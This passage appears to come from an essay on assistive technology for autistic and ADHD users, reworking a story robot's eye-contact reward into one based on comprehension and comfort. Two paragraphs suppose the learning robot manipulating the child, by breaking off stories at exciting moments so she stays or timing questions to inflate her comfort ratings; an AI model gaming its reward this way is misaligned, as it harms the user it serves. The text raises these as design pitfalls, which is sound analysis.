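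**The enactive approach.** Enactivism is the philosophical view that people make sense of the world by acting in it, with a particular body and particular needs. At a pedestrian crossing, a blind person relies on the clicking signal and a deaf person on the light. Van Huizen and colleagues apply this view to autism and ask designers to consider four sides of a person's experience: sensory, habitual, social and affective. A phone reminder might fail on any of these, because its sound hurts, its timing breaks a routine, colleagues notice it, or it brings back memories of being nagged.

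A developer would therefore study how a person's day already works before choosing what a device should do, and would treat an abandoned device as a sign of bad design before blaming the user. The theory is less helpful for predicting which device will succeed, because if every rejected device counts as a threat to someone's autonomy, any failure can be explained that way afterwards. Leisman, Roy and Alfasi (2026) reach a similar position from research on perception in *Perception as self-organizing interaction*. They propose adaptive technology that supports autistic people's perception "without imposing normative behavioral models", but they have not built or tested it.

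**Cripping AI.** Tang and colleagues offer three tenets, which they present as a starting point and not as a fixed method.

| Tenet | What a developer would do differently |
|---|---|
| Expose disability politics | Examine who decided what counts as normal, and support neurodivergent expression instead of training people to imitate others |
| Honour "cripistemologies" (knowledge that comes from living with a disability) | Let people interpret their own data, and test the system in tasks they really do |
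| Respect "crip labour" (the work disabled people do to make things accessible) | Count the effort the system demands of its users, and provide human help when it fails |

The third tenet creates a difficulty for systems with user-set goals. Users have to choose an aim, adjust thresholds and correct mistakes, and a person with ADHD may want a tool precisely because that sort of work is hard. AudioBuddy's alerts failed partly for this reason. A sensible default reduces the work, but the developer then has to decide what is sensible and can reintroduce neurotypical norms in doing so.

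### Reworking the eye-contact trainer

The hypothetical story robot described earlier gave a girl a reward of 1 if she looked at its face for two seconds and 0 otherwise. Its developers could replace the parts one at a time.

To set the target, they ask the girl what she wants, and she says she wants to know what happens in the story. If they change nothing else, the software will still have only her gaze as input, so it will give her the same prompts as before.

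**Data.** The camera therefore has to go. After each story the robot asks four questions, which she can answer by speaking, tapping a picture or pointing. Let g be the share she gets right. She also marks how comfortable she felt, which gives a number c between 0 and 1. With her help, the developers set c₀, the lowest level of comfort that is acceptable to her. The new reward, R, is:

R = g if c ≥ c₀

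R = 0 if c < c₀

The table applies both rewards to the same four situations as before, with invented figures and c₀ set at 0.5.

| What the girl does | g | c | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the robot and follows the story | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks at the robot, but is so uncomfortable that she loses track | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Looks at the carpet and follows the story | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
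| Looks at the carpet and ignores the story | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 |

Her gaze no longer affects the result. If g and c were added together, the robot could trade her comfort for better answers. A session with g = 1 and c = 0.2 would score 1.2, while one with g = 0.5 and c = 0.6 would score 1.1. Under the rule with a minimum, the first session scores 0 and the second scores 0.5.

In the new design, the robot receives the score instead of the girl, because praising her for every correct answer would turn story time into a test. After a low score, the robot tries a slower pace, a quieter voice or a shorter story.

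The girl can change the aim, raise c₀, skip the questions or switch the robot off. If the robot learns from its rewards, the developers need to be careful about how they score stories she interrupts by switching it off. If an interrupted story counts as 0, the robot may learn to stop her from leaving, perhaps by always breaking off at an exciting moment. If the developers discard interrupted stories, the robot receives no penalty for driving her away on a bad day. They would have to count these stories separately and ask her why she stopped.

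A trial would measure whether the child also follows stories better when her father reads them, and whether she still chooses to use the robot after a month. To measure comfort, the developers could learn from *Trigger Sound Suppression for Misophonia* (2026), a study of software that removes sounds such as chewing. Thirty adults listened to five-second recordings and rated their distress from 1 to 10 straight after each one, without knowing which recordings the software had processed. But it would be harder to keep a child from noticing which version of a robot she had.

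The new robot is much harder to evaluate. A camera that takes 25 readings a second collects 15,000 during a ten-minute story, while the new design produces four answers and one rating. The robot would therefore learn slowly, and a lucky guess would make a large difference. The girl might also say she was comfortable because she wanted to please an adult. If the robot chose when to ask, it could learn to ask just after a joke, when her rating might be higher, so the developers should fix the moment in advance.

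Comparing children also becomes difficult, because each may have a different goal. Clinicians already use goal attainment scaling to compare people with different goals. The person and the clinician agree on a goal and describe five possible results beforehand, from −2 (much less than expected) to +2 (much more). Researchers can then average the scores, but anyone can get a high score by choosing an easy goal.

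### Whose goal it really is

People can choose goals because others have made them ashamed. Le notes that neurodivergent people often internalise the stigma they face, and the reworked robot would not prevent that stigma from shaping their goals. A 17-year-old might choose eye contact as his goal because he has a job interview, or because classmates have mocked him for years.

Developers cannot tell these cases apart from the goal alone, and most people's goals come partly from others. But developers can ask what the goal is for and offer more than one way to reach it. If the teenager wants interviewers to think he is listening, the program could ask practice interviewers whether he seemed to be. He could then look at their noses, take notes or explain that he listens better when he looks away. He should also be able to drop the goal after the interview.

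Adults can also mistake their own goals for a child's. Le discusses a project in which therapists and teachers linked empowering children with ADHD to having them reflect and express themselves through technology. Le asks whether the children were already reflecting in ways adults did not recognise.

### People who cannot easily state a goal

*Inclusive Practices for Child-Centered AI Design and Testing* (2024) argues that children with sensory differences can and should help to design and test AI, if both the technology and the process adapt to them. The noise workshops support this for children as young as eight, but they do not show how to consult a two-year-old or an adult with a severe intellectual disability.

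For these users, somebody else has to estimate both g and c. A mother may know her son's signs of distress well, but she is still guessing, and she may want the session to succeed. Repeated choices are a useful check on her guesses. If the boy can reach two versions of a toy on different days and keeps going back to one, he has expressed a preference, though only between the versions that adults have offered him.

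Changing the surroundings is often safer for such users. Making the room quieter doesn't require the boy to do anything, and his carers can see whether he uncovers his ears.

### Regulators, insurers and thin evidence

A company may find it easier to sell a system that aims for typical behaviour, since the FDA has already accepted a measure of such behaviour for EndeavorRx. If the girl with the story robot understands more but doesn't look at people more often, her score on an autism scale may not change, and an insurer that pays for reduced symptoms would see no benefit.

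Developers could make users' own goals the main measure in a trial and report symptom scores alongside it. This would give regulators a familiar measure, but the company might end up designing the product to improve that score. Developers could also sell the product as an ordinary household device and make no medical claims. They would avoid the symptom score, but families would probably have to pay for the device themselves.

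Robot therapy has been tested in randomised trials, whereas NeuroBridge was tested in one session with 12 people and AudioBuddy over two weeks with 11, both without a comparison group. The robot trials mostly measured social skills and symptoms, so they do not show that typical behaviour is the better goal, but their weaknesses are not evidence for the alternatives.

How much evidence a system needs should depend partly on the harm it could cause. An adult who tries a reminder light and dislikes it loses very little. A child who wears a sound filter all day might become more sensitive to noise, a risk some researchers already see in ear protection, so a filter needs a long trial before schools hand it out. NeuroBridge would be easier to test. Autistic people could talk to partners who had used it and partners who had not, without knowing which were which, and say which conversations they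 would like to continue.
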